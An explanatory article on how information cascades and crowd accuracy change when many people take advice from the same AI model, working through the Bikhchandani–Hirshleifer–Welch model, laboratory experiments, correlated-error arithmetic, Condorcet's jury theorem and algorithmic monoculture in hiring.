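# Information cascades when many people consult the same AI model

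## What is an information cascade?

In an information cascade, each person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know, because the visible choices of earlier people outweigh it. Once a cascade begins, further choices add no evidence. Economists developed the idea in the early 1990s to explain fads and other sudden swings in mass behaviour, and researchers in law, political science, psychology and zoology soon took it up. It matters for artificial intelligence because more than a billion people now ask a few chatbots their questions, and many of them also watch what others do.

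Suppose every owner on a street of ten houses wants solar panels, and two local firms, A and B, install them. The owner of House 1 asks a chatbot which firm is better. It favours A, so the owner signs with A and puts the firm's board in the front garden. The owner of House 2 asks the same chatbot, gets the same answer and does the same. The owner of House 3 has a cousin who had trouble with A, but assumes the two neighbours had their own reasons for choosing it. Their choices seem to outweigh one bad experience, so this owner signs with A as well. The owner of House 4 sees three boards, and eventually all ten gardens have one. A passer-by would take them for ten separate judgements, but most of the agreement comes from a single chatbot answer, and the owners after House 3 never learned about the cousin's trouble with A.

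Houses 1 and 2 agreed because they used the same source, while House 3 agreed because it copied. The classic theory covers only copying, and it is easiest to understand without the chatbot at first.

### The model of 1992

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose one after another. In the simplest version, they choose between two options, A and B, which are at first equally likely to be the better one. Each person gets a private signal, a piece of evidence that the others cannot see. It points to the better option with probability *q*, called its precision, which is above one half. Given which option is better, the signals are independent. Everyone sees all the earlier choices, in order, but not the signals behind them. Nobody gains from conforming, everyone reasons by Bayes's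 rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence), and everyone knows that the others do too.

Suppose *q* is 0.7. The first person has only their own signal and follows it, so everyone later can infer that signal from the choice. Suppose the first person chose A. If the second person's signal also favours A, they choose A too. If it favours B, the two signals cancel and the odds return to even. Assume for now that people break ties by following their own signal. The second choice then also reveals the signal behind it, so two choices of A mean two signals for A. The probability of two such signals is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if A is better and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if B is. Anyone who has seen only these two choices should therefore believe that A is better with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845.

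Now a third person arrives with a signal for B. It cancels one of the two earlier signals, and the probability that A is better drops from 0.845 to 0.70. The third person still chooses A because it is more likely to be better. But they would also have chosen A with a signal for A, so the fourth person learns nothing from this choice. The fourth person therefore faces the same problem as the third, and so does everyone after that, which makes this an information cascade. Nobody in it has reasoned badly or felt any pressure to fit in.

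A cascade that settles on the worse option is called a wrong cascade. We can work out how often this happens by considering the line two people at a time. If both people in a pair choose the same option, a cascade starts. If they choose differently, their signals cancel out and the next pair starts afresh.

| At *q* = 0.7 | Own signal settles a tie | A coin settles a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the better option | 0.49 | 0.595 |
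| Both choose the worse option | 0.09 | 0.195 |
| They split | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Chance that the eventual cascade is wrong | 0.09/0.58 = 15.5% | 0.195/0.79 = 24.7% |

If people settle ties by following their own signals, the first pair starts a wrong cascade with probability 0.09. The second pair can start one only if the first pair splits, which happens with probability 0.42, so its probability is 0.42 × 0.09. Each later pair adds another factor of 0.42. The total probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + …) = 0.09/(1 − 0.42), or about 15.5 percent.

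Bikhchandani and colleagues instead had the second person toss a coin when their signal contradicts the first choice, so they join that choice half the time. Two wrong choices in a row can then come from two wrong signals (0.09), or from a wrong signal followed by a right signal and an unlucky toss (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105), for a total of 0.195. Coin tosses also add 0.105 to the probability that both people choose the better option, which leaves a probability of 0.21 that they split. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or 24.7 percent. The coin toss raises this chance because it makes the second choice less reliable evidence of the second person's signal. Two matching choices now justify a belief of only 0.753 that the chosen option is better. A contrary signal lowers the third person's belief to 0.567, which is still enough to follow.

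The tie rule is a technical convenience, yet it changes the answer by nine percentage points, so neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast. Under both rules, cascades start quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people is 1.3 percent if people break ties by following their own signal, and 0.04 percent if they toss a coin.

### What choices leave out

At *q* = 0.7, even someone who joins a cascade does better than a person deciding alone, who is wrong 30 percent of the time. But if 101 people could see each other's signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 0.01 percent of the time. When people see only earlier choices, the error rate stays at 15.5 or 24.7 percent, whether the line holds a hundred people or a million.

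An example shows why. Suppose the first two people get signals for A and the next fifty get signals for B. If signals are visible, the evidence is tied at the fourth person and favours B from the fifth, so people switch to B. If only choices are visible, the third person and everyone after picks A, and none of the fifty signals for B is passed on. If two of the B signals had come first instead, everyone would have picked B. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), measures the loss against the gain that visible signals would have brought over deciding alone. With the coin rule, people get less than half of that gain whatever the precision, and only about 18 percent of it at *q* = 0.7.

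Some of the information is lost because people can choose between only two options. Someone who is 51 percent sure of A makes the same choice as someone who is 99 percent sure. If people could choose from a fine enough scale, their choices would vary with their evidence and reveal it to others. A few extra options may not be enough, though. In one example from the survey, people guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1, and their loss is the square of their error. Each person's signal is right 70 percent of the time, and the permitted answers are 0, ½ and 1. The first person should say ½ whatever their signal, because the expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for following the signal. That answer carries no information, and everyone copies it. With five permitted answers, the long-run error falls from 0.5 to below 0.2.

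Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached much the same result, and opened with an example in which a hundred people choose in turn between two restaurants. It is common knowledge that restaurant A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of the hundred have private signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first, so the second person relies on A's slight initial edge and goes there too. Everyone else does the same, although the signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Had the second person followed their own signal, the third would have had good reason to choose B, and the rest would have followed. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, because people who join the crowd withhold evidence from everyone who chooses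 later without losing anything themselves.

In Banerjee's formal model, unlike the restaurant story, people choose among all the points on a line, only one point is rewarded, and some people have no signal at all. Because a near miss gets no reward, the only sensible way to use someone else's choice is to copy it exactly. The crowd can still settle on a wrong point, even though with a continuous range of options, small differences in people's choices would normally reveal some of their evidence.

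### Signals of unlimited strength

In the worked example, everyone has weak evidence, and a private signal can shift the odds by a factor of at most 7/3. Once the crowd's lead is bigger than that, no private signal can overturn it. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) removes this limit. It calls signals bounded if there is a ceiling on how sure a private signal can make anyone, and unbounded if there is none. With unbounded signals, someone occasionally gets evidence strong enough to overturn any given lead.

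The long-run outcome depends on whether signals are bounded. Suppose each person's signal is a score between 0 and 1. If the highest scores are at most three times as likely when A is better as when B is, signals are bounded and the line can stick with the wrong option forever. If that ratio grows without limit as the score nears 1, there is always some chance that the next person will choose differently from those before. Each choice to go along then gives a little evidence, because it shows that this person did not have overwhelming evidence to the contrary. Beliefs therefore keep changing, and with probability one the line eventually settles on the right option.

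Herding means that everyone makes the same choice from some point on, for whatever reason. When signals are unbounded, people still herd on the correct option, but without a cascade. *Pathological Outcomes* adds that when people want different things, their choices can stay split between two actions forever, while the record of past choices no longer gives anyone decisive evidence about which to choose.

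This is an important correction to the theory, but I think it makes less difference to most everyday decisions.

This correction matters a great deal for the theory but probably less for everyday decisions. A cousin's bad experience with an installer, for example, would not outweigh a large enough lead. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from a world without them, and that learning with unbounded signals can be so slow that it appears to have stopped.

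### Do real people do this?

Anderson and Holt tested the model in a 1997 laboratory experiment. In their main design, urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held two dark balls and one light ball. They chose the urn by rolling a die. Six students then took turns, in random order, to draw one ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they believed was in use. Each student earned two dollars for a correct answer. The ball was the private signal, which pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and the announcements were the visible choices. In 56 rounds, the earlier announcements became lopsided enough for a cascade to be possible. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73 percent, and some settled on the wrong urn.

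Hung and Plott, in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and extended it to groups that decide by majority and groups that are rewarded for conformity. It is less certain that people join cascades through Bayesian updating. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this experimentally in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little evidence for it. The crude rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

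If people give their own evidence more weight than the theory predicts, cascades should start later and break more often than the arithmetic above implies, which gives people later in the line more information. But cascades still formed in 41 of 56 cases, and the same behaviour occurs when the stakes are much higher than two dollars. The 2021 survey cites a study by Zhang of patients waiting for a transplant, who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down.

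### Three routes to the same answer

In the street example, ten boards for firm A could have appeared for different reasons. The owners may have imitated each other, relied on a common source, or separately looked into the matter and found that A really is better. The boards look the same in every case, but their strength as evidence differs greatly.

The following examples all use a precision of 0.7. If ten owners each followed independent evidence and all chose A, the odds that A is better are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to one. If the first two followed their own evidence and the other eight copied them, the odds are (7/3)², or a little over five to one. If all ten followed one chatbot whose answers are right 70 percent of the time, the odds are seven to three, the same as if only one owner had asked it.

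Full agreement is a clue to how people reached it. Ten people with independent signals of precision 0.7 are all right only 2.8 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰), and the typical split is seven to three. At a precision of 0.99, they are all right 90 percent of the time. Independent answers to an easy question are therefore likely to agree, but unanimity on a hard question is a reason to suspect that people copied each other or all read the same thing.

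Bikhchandani and colleagues list the other main causes of uniform behaviour: penalties for deviants, a direct benefit from doing what others do (such as driving on the same side of the road), a preference for conformity, and people telling each other what they know. All of these can operate alongside a cascade. The first three can keep people behaving alike even when everyone knows that the choice is bad, whereas a cascade depends on people believing that the others knew something.

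### Where the chatbot comes in

Suppose all ten owners ask the chatbot at home, all get the answer A, and no boards go up. The answer is then a common signal, one piece of advice that reaches many people. If each owner trusts it more than a cousin's story, all ten choose A. They agree without following one another, so they would have made the same choices even if they had lived in different countries.

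A cascade in the 1992 sense requires people who have seen earlier choices, and nobody here has. The 2021 survey also uses the term when a whole line of people defers to one public announcement. The narrower sense is more useful for chatbots because the two kinds of agreement respond to different changes. Removing the boards that show earlier choices stops people from copying each other, but they are still influenced by an answer they all receive.

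If the boards are visible again, the owner of House 3, who has not asked the chatbot, sees two boards for A and has the cousin's story against it. If the owner treats the boards as two separate judgements of precision 0.7, and gives the cousin's story the same precision, the earlier calculation applies. The owner's belief in A is 0.845 after seeing the boards and falls to 0.70 after taking the story into account, so House 3 signs with A. If the owner had known that both boards came from one answer, they would have counted one signal for A and one against. The chances would then have been even, and the cousin's story could have decided the choice.

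So a cascade can start here on half the evidence it appears to have. The model of 1992 assumes that private signals are independent, and a shared chatbot breaks that assumption even before anyone copies a neighbour. House 3's mistake is called correlation neglect, which means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. The mistake is easier to make if House 3's owner has asked the chatbot too. The owner then sees the same answer three times, once on a screen and twice in the neighbours' gardens, and would have to know how the neighbours decided in order to count it only once. How much this adds to the risk of a wrong cascade depends on how many people rely on the chatbot and how often it is right.

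### How many people, how few models

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT each week, and over 100 million of them pay for it. The figures come from a press briefing that Bloomberg covered, and DoNews relayed them on 3 December 2026 in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February, OpenAI had reported 900 million weekly users.

Not all of that is advice. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. By the end of that period, according to Tech Digest, people were looking for information in 24 percent of them, up from 14 percent a year earlier. The study's broader category of "asking" fits the present question better, because it covers requests for advice or for information that would improve the user's own judgement, as opposed to handing over a task. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, quotes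 its share as 51.6 percent. These numbers are well over a year old, and the audience has grown a great deal from the 700 million people a week that the study reported.

Comparisons with Google are less reliable. In October 2025 Peec AI, another marketing firm, estimated that ChatGPT's information-seeking prompts equaled about 4.3 percent of Google's daily searches. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave a figure of about 20 percent in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology. According to the interview summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), Fry's figure includes any request that would once have gone to a search engine. The earlier estimate used a different definition, so some of the apparent fivefold rise may come from the change in definition. Google also places AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above ordinary search results. Peec AI puts their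 audience at 2.5 billion users a month, so many people consult a model without opening a chatbot.

The best recent figures on how few models people use are for chatbot apps. Fortune (2026), using data from the research firm Apptopia, reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 percent. Their combined share fell from 84 percent to about 70, so the market is less concentrated, but two companies still account for most of it. App share is also an imperfect measure of model share, since one company may run several models under a single name and replace them every few months. The move from ChatGPT to Gemini makes people's sources more independent only if the two do not tend to be wrong about the same things.

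## How can advice that helps each person make the group less accurate?

A group's average answer is often more accurate than most of its members' answers because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. When everyone takes advice from the same AI model, each person's answer may improve, but the remaining mistakes become more alike and cancel less, so the group's average can become less accurate.

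*Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) recounts a classic case in which eight hundred people at a county fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1 percent of the true weight. Suppose a sign at the gate had given a weight 100 pounds too high. Most guesses would have been higher as a result, and asking another eight hundred visitors would not have corrected the error.

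### Why shared errors survive averaging

Suppose *n* people estimate the same number. None of them leans systematically high or low, and each person's error has variance σ², which is the average size of the squared error. The error correlation ρ measures how far two people err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the sum of all the errors has *n* terms of σ², one per person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the group's average:

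σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As the group grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays where it is. The effective number of judgements, meaning how many independent judgements would be as informative as the correlated ones, is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nobody comparing two people's answers would notice a correlation of 0.1, but it reduces the effective number of people in a group of a thousand to about 10. With a million people, the effective number is still about 10, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

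### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, is the equivalent result for questions with two possible answers. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong. With three voters, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). At *p* = 0.7, this is 78.4 percent, and a majority of 101 voters is almost always right.

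Suppose 30 of those 101 voters adopt the answer of one AI model that is right 90 percent of the time. Each of the 30 becomes much more accurate. But when the model is wrong, all 30 vote the wrong way, and 51 of the other 71 must be right to outvote them, which happens only about 42 percent of the time. The majority is therefore wrong in nearly 6 percent of cases, up from less than 0.01 percent. If 51 people adopt the model's answer, the other 50 votes can't change the result, so the majority is right exactly as often as the model is.

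Panels of AI advisers have the same weakness, and too much agreement on hard questions is a warning sign there too. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement a user should expect from independent advisers. With twenty advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61 percent of the time.

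Human committees fall short of the theorem's prediction even without AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which participants without AI help were right on 77.8 percent of the test cases. The formula for three independent voters of that accuracy predicts that their majority would be right 87.4 percent of the time. The actual committees were right 82.1 percent of the time.

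Another group had AI help on the first fifteen cases and then worked alone on the next fifteen. On the later cases, individuals were right 87.7 percent of the time and committees 93.2 percent, which was 2.6 points short of the 95.8 percent benchmark. This shortfall was half as large as in the group without AI. In a third group, which had AI help during training, individuals also improved, but the shortfall was slightly larger than without AI. So AI help does not necessarily make people's errors more alike. The effect may depend on whether people learn from the AI and then judge for themselves, or see its answer when they decide.

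### A hundred people and one adviser

Suppose a hundred people estimate the cost of a bridge, in millions. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10. They all consult the same AI model, whose error has a standard deviation of 4 and is unrelated to theirs. Everyone then moves halfway from their own estimate to the AI's.

The weight on advice, *w*, measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who adopts it. Experimenters measure it by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again. A person who first says 80, sees 100 and then says 90 has a weight of 0.5. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used this method and found that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm, especially on hard questions.

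Each person's new error is half their old error plus half the AI's. Its typical size (the root of the average squared error) falls from 10 to √(5² + 2²) = 5.4, so the advice makes each person more accurate on average.

Before the advice, the group's average had a typical error of 10/√100 = 1. After it, people's own errors contribute only 0.5 to the average. But the AI adds the same error of 2 to every estimate, so averaging cannot reduce it. The group's error is therefore √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.1, about twice what it was. In terms of the formulas above, the advice has raised the error correlation from 0 to 0.14, and the hundred estimates are now equivalent to only about seven independent judgements.

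Suppose everyone also shares a bias of 5, perhaps because people tend to forget the same kinds of cost. Averaging doesn't remove that bias, so the group's error before the advice is √(5² + 1²) = 5.1. Moving halfway to an unbiased AI halves the bias and reduces the group's error to 3.2, so the same advice at the same weight now helps the group as well as each person.

| Weight on the AI's advice | One person's error, no shared bias | Group's error, no shared bias | Group's error, shared bias of 5 |
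|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.06 | 9.4 | 0.97 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.86 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without a shared bias, someone who wants the most accurate estimate should put a weight of 0.86 on the AI, because its error is much smaller than their own. The best weight for the group's average is 0.06, because that average was already four times as accurate as the AI. So the group becomes less accurate if each person makes the best use of the advice for their own estimate.

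More generally, let *a*² be the AI's average squared error and *E* the average squared error of the group's average before the advice, including any shared bias. As long as the AI's error is unrelated to the group's, shared advice improves the average if

*a*² < *E*(2 − *w*)/*w*

At a weight of 0.5, the advice makes the group more accurate only if the AI's squared error is less than three times the group's. The AI's squared error is 16, so the advice does harm in the unbiased example, where the group's is 1, and helps with the bias, where the group's is 26. A shared bias of about 2.1 would be enough for the advice to help. Without any bias, advice at this weight would help a group of up to 18 people and harm any larger group.

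The weakest part of this argument may be the assumption that the AI's error is unrelated to the group's. A model that has learned from human writing could easily have picked up the same bias. If the AI is also biased by 5 in the same direction, on top of its random error, its advice leaves the group's bias unchanged and adds an error that everyone shares, so the group's error rises from 5.1 to 5.4. The case for shared advice therefore depends heavily on whether the AI's biases differ from those of the people it advises.

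### What happens when people see a shared number

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known experiment on this problem, which did not involve AI. In Zurich, 144 students in groups of twelve answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006, and answered each one five times in a row. Between rounds, they saw nothing for some questions, the average of the group's last estimates for others, and everyone's estimates for the rest. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

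Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers more similar. The students also became more confident, although the group's estimate had not improved significantly. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to be sure of enclosing it. Someone who consulted such a group would find confident people who agreed closely, sometimes around a wrong number.

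The title promises a little more than the data deliver, however. The error of the group's estimate did not rise. It fell slightly, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to a quirk of the design. Most students guessed too low, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average that everyone saw far above the truth, and so the feedback dragged low estimates up. For the question about murders, the true figure was 198 and the average of the first guesses was 838. (For their own measure of group accuracy, the researchers used the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to huge guesses. It came to 174.)

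They also use an identity that helps explain the bridge example. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the estimates move closer together while the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. So the Zurich students probably did become more accurate individually, but the group improved very little. In the bridge example without bias, the members' average squared error falls by 71, from 100 to 29. The variance of their estimates falls slightly more, from 99 to 24.75, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4.25.

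Later work disputes how general the harm is. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017) found that social influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks, where everyone has an equal say. It made estimates worse in centralised networks, where a few people have most of the influence, according to Northwestern University's summary of the experiment, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* A group whose members all consult the same AI model looks like an extreme case of a centralised network.

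Centralised influence can sometimes make a group more accurate, though. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one in Zurich. In their model, the group's final estimate is a weighted average of one central person's estimate and the average of everyone's first estimates, as in the bridge example but with a person in place of the AI. Groups did better with equal influence when the first estimates followed a bell curve, but better with centralised influence when a few people made wildly high guesses. A randomly chosen central person is unlikely to be one of those few, and so usually pulls the group back towards ordinary values.

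Most of the questions in the four experiments were of the second kind, so this result is not rare. It depends on averaging the estimates, though. Anyone who collects them can take the median instead, which also limits the effect of wild guesses without giving one source extra influence.

Simoiu and colleagues tested several kinds of influence on a much larger set of questions. Nearly 2,000 people gave more than 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions, on topics from the ages of celebrities to the outcomes of elections. The researchers took the median or the most popular answer as the crowd's answer, and on a typical question it beat about 65 percent of individuals. Seeing the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people, made little difference to the crowd's accuracy, but seeing the crowd's answer so far reduced it. Of the three displays, the last is the most like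 a shared chatbot, because everyone who arrives at about the same time sees the same summary, while the recent answers change with every new arrival.

### Getting the crowd's knowledge back

Experiments with AI advisers have given less worrying results than the bridge example. *AI-augmented predictions* gave forecasters an assistant built on a large language model. With one outlying question removed, the assistant raised accuracy by 41 percent, and a deliberately noisy version raised it by 29 percent. The study found no consistent evidence that the assistant made the crowd less accurate by reducing its diversity. However, the comparison group had a weaker AI assistant that gave no specific forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how a crowd without AI would have done.

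*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, considers a manager who gives several experts the same AI forecast, lets each of them combine it with what they know, and averages the results. It identifies two separate problems with that average. The AI's forecast can have too much influence, because it is useful to each expert individually and so gets counted many times. The experts may also give it too little or too much weight in their own forecasts.

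The theoretical part is a simplified Bayesian model of how the AI's information and the experts' information combine. The paper uses this model to derive a procedure for recovering the most accurate forecast that all this information would support. The manager averages the forecasts people made before they saw the AI's forecast, and separately averages the ones they made afterwards. The manager then moves the second average towards the first or further away from it, which the paper calls pivoting.

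The bridge example shows why the correction could go in either direction. Suppose the first average is 100 and the second is 110. Everyone moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, so that estimate must have been 120. If the crowd has no shared bias, the best weight on the AI is 0.06 and the best estimate is about 101, so the manager should undo most of the movement. If the crowd has a shared bias of 5, the best weight is about 0.62 and the best estimate is about 112, slightly above the second average, because people did not move far enough.

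In three laboratory experiments, the paper's corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI-assisted crowd, the AI alone and the crowd without AI, and in many cases more accurate. This is encouraging because nobody has to ignore good advice. Each expert can use the AI as they like, and the manager corrects the average afterwards.

The main practical obstacle is getting a first average that the AI hasn't influenced. People who open a chatbot before forming a view have no earlier estimate to record, and those who have already talked to the same model at home may give first estimates that contain its answer. The manager also has to work out how far to pivot, which in the bridge example depends on how accurate the crowd and the AI are. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) considers panels with no track record. It builds on work by Palley and Soll (2019), who asked each judge for an estimate and a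 prediction of the other judges' average estimate. Those predictions reflect information that all the judges share, so they can be used to estimate how much of the average merely repeats that information.

### When the people advised are competitors

So far everyone has been estimating the same number, and one person's answer took nothing away from anyone else. Employers who choose among the same applicants are competing, because only one of them can hire the best candidate. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture, their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, can do harm there too, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method it replaces.

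In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or use an algorithm that ranks them with less error. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, mistakes included. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.15 for the algorithm. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5 percent of the time. Working through the possible rankings gives the average value of a firm's hire:

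| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and get 1.233 each, less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their own rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

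The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it usually gets its own first choice, and it may spot a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. The paper compares this to a committee filling two posts. Under many models of error, the committee should make its first hire, then rank the remaining candidates from scratch the next day and hire the new favourite.

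Their theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they do worse in total as a result. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing an algorithm has no effect. In one case with fifteen candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

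The harm also disappears if the algorithm is good enough. With a factor of about 2.23 or more in place of 2.15, the two firms in the table would be better off sharing it. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan report are also modest. In one example with two firms the loss is about 4 percent, and in one with three firms each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. But they show that the loss can in principle be much larger when a bad hire costs more than it brings in. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. I take the paradox as proof that better advice can make a whole market worse off, but only as weak evidence that it usually does much harm.

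Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, consider what applicants gain as well as what firms gain, in a market with many of both. They agree that firms sharing an algorithm make worse hires than firms judging independently, provided the errors meet certain conditions. But they find that more applicants get the job they most want when firms share an algorithm. An applicant whom the algorithm rates highly gets offers from many firms and can choose among them, whereas if firms judge independently, an applicant's favourite firm may by chance reject them while another accepts them.

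The number of jobs is the same whether or not firms share an algorithm, so if some applicants gain from sharing, others lose. Applicants whom the shared algorithm underrates are underrated at every firm that uses it. Whether an applicant should prefer monoculture depends on how strong they are and how much risk they can bear. Those who badly need a job may well prefer many independent judges.

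## Does a shared AI adviser make wrong cascades more likely?

A shared AI adviser can raise or lower the chance of a wrong cascade, depending on how accurate it is, how many people use it and whether others allow for its influence. In the bridge example, a hundred people took the same advice but never saw each other's estimates. The owners on the street of ten houses see each other's choices, so those who never asked the AI can still copy its mistake.

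### Two opposite effects

*AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared adviser to the 1992 model. The two firms start out equally likely to be the better one. The AI gives all its users the same answer, which is right with probability *qA*. Owners choose one after another. Each is an AI user with probability λ, the adoption rate, and an AI user's only signal is the AI's answer. Otherwise the owner is an independent, who gets a fresh private signal that is right with probability *qI*. Everyone also sees the earlier choices, but not which owners used the AI. They all know λ, *qA* and *qI*, and they reason by Bayes's rule.

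Suppose half of all owners use the AI, and the AI and each private signal are correct 70 percent of the time. The first two owners are both AI users a quarter of the time, and then they always agree. This raises the chance that the first two choices match from 58 percent without the AI to 68.5 percent. Wang calls this the echo-herding effect. But owners who know about the AI realise that two matching choices may come from one answer, so the match should make them only 79 percent confident that the chosen firm is the right one, down from 84.5 percent. This echo-discount effect gives later owners more reason to trust their own evidence.

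In this example, the discount is too small to prevent a cascade. A third owner with contrary evidence still thinks the firm the first two chose has a 62 percent chance of being better, so she chooses it too. When the first two choices match, they are wrong 20.8 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent without AI.

### An AI that is less accurate than the people

Suppose *qA* is below *qI*, and the first owner chooses firm A. An AI user whose answer favours B can work out that the first owner was an independent, since another AI user would have chosen B. An independent's signal is better than the AI's, so the AI user ignores the AI's answer and chooses A. An AI user whose answer favours A also chooses A. The neighbours therefore can't learn anything about the AI's answer from these choices, and they can't tell them apart from the choices of independents.

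According to Wang, the AI's answer never becomes public in this case, and the effect on society depends on how people break ties. If people follow their own signals when tied, any number of AI users makes wrong cascades more likely than without AI. If they toss a coin, a small share of AI users makes wrong cascades less likely, but a share above one half makes them more likely.

The improvement under the coin rule probably deserves little weight because it depends on exact ties. Without AI, a second owner whose signal contradicts the first choice faces an exact tie and tosses a coin. A few weak AI users make the first choice slightly less reliable than a private signal, so the second owner follows their own signal instead, and their choice gives the rest of the street some information. Exact ties are common in the model because everyone's evidence is equally strong, but there is no reason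 to expect many in real decisions.

### An AI that is more accurate

If *qA* is above *qI*, the first choice is slightly stronger evidence than one private signal, because it may have come from the AI. Every later independent therefore follows it, one step earlier than without AI. But an AI user whose answer favours the other firm does not follow, because this user knows that the first owner was an independent and that the AI is more reliable. Since independents would never break the run, everyone recognises the dissenting choice as the AI's answer.

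The dissent can come late. If 10 percent of owners use the AI, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the next twenty owners uses it, in which case twenty-one identical boards could reflect only one person's signal.

To determine the final outcome, the AI's answer, once public, must outweigh both the first owner's signal and the contrary signal that the next independent may have. It must therefore be stronger than two private signals together, which at *qI* = 0.7 means a precision above 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. Above this threshold, society errs exactly as often as the AI does, with probability 1 − *qA*. Neither the number of AI users nor the quality of the independents' evidence then affects the final outcome, although a larger share of AI users brings it about sooner.

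### Why a better AI can do harm

Between 0.7 and 0.845, the AI's answer becomes public without settling the matter, and independents go back to using their own signals for a while. Wang plots the chance of a wrong cascade for *qI* = 0.7 and λ = 0.1. It generally falls as the AI improves, but it jumps up twice, by 2.9 and 3.8 percentage points. Working through the rules of the model gives these values:

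| AI's precision | AI's own error | Chance of a wrong cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 29% | 17.9% |
| 0.73 | 27% | 17.0% |
| 0.74 | 26% | 19.3% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 15.6% |
| 0.84 | 16% | 12.0% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 15.0% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 10.0% |

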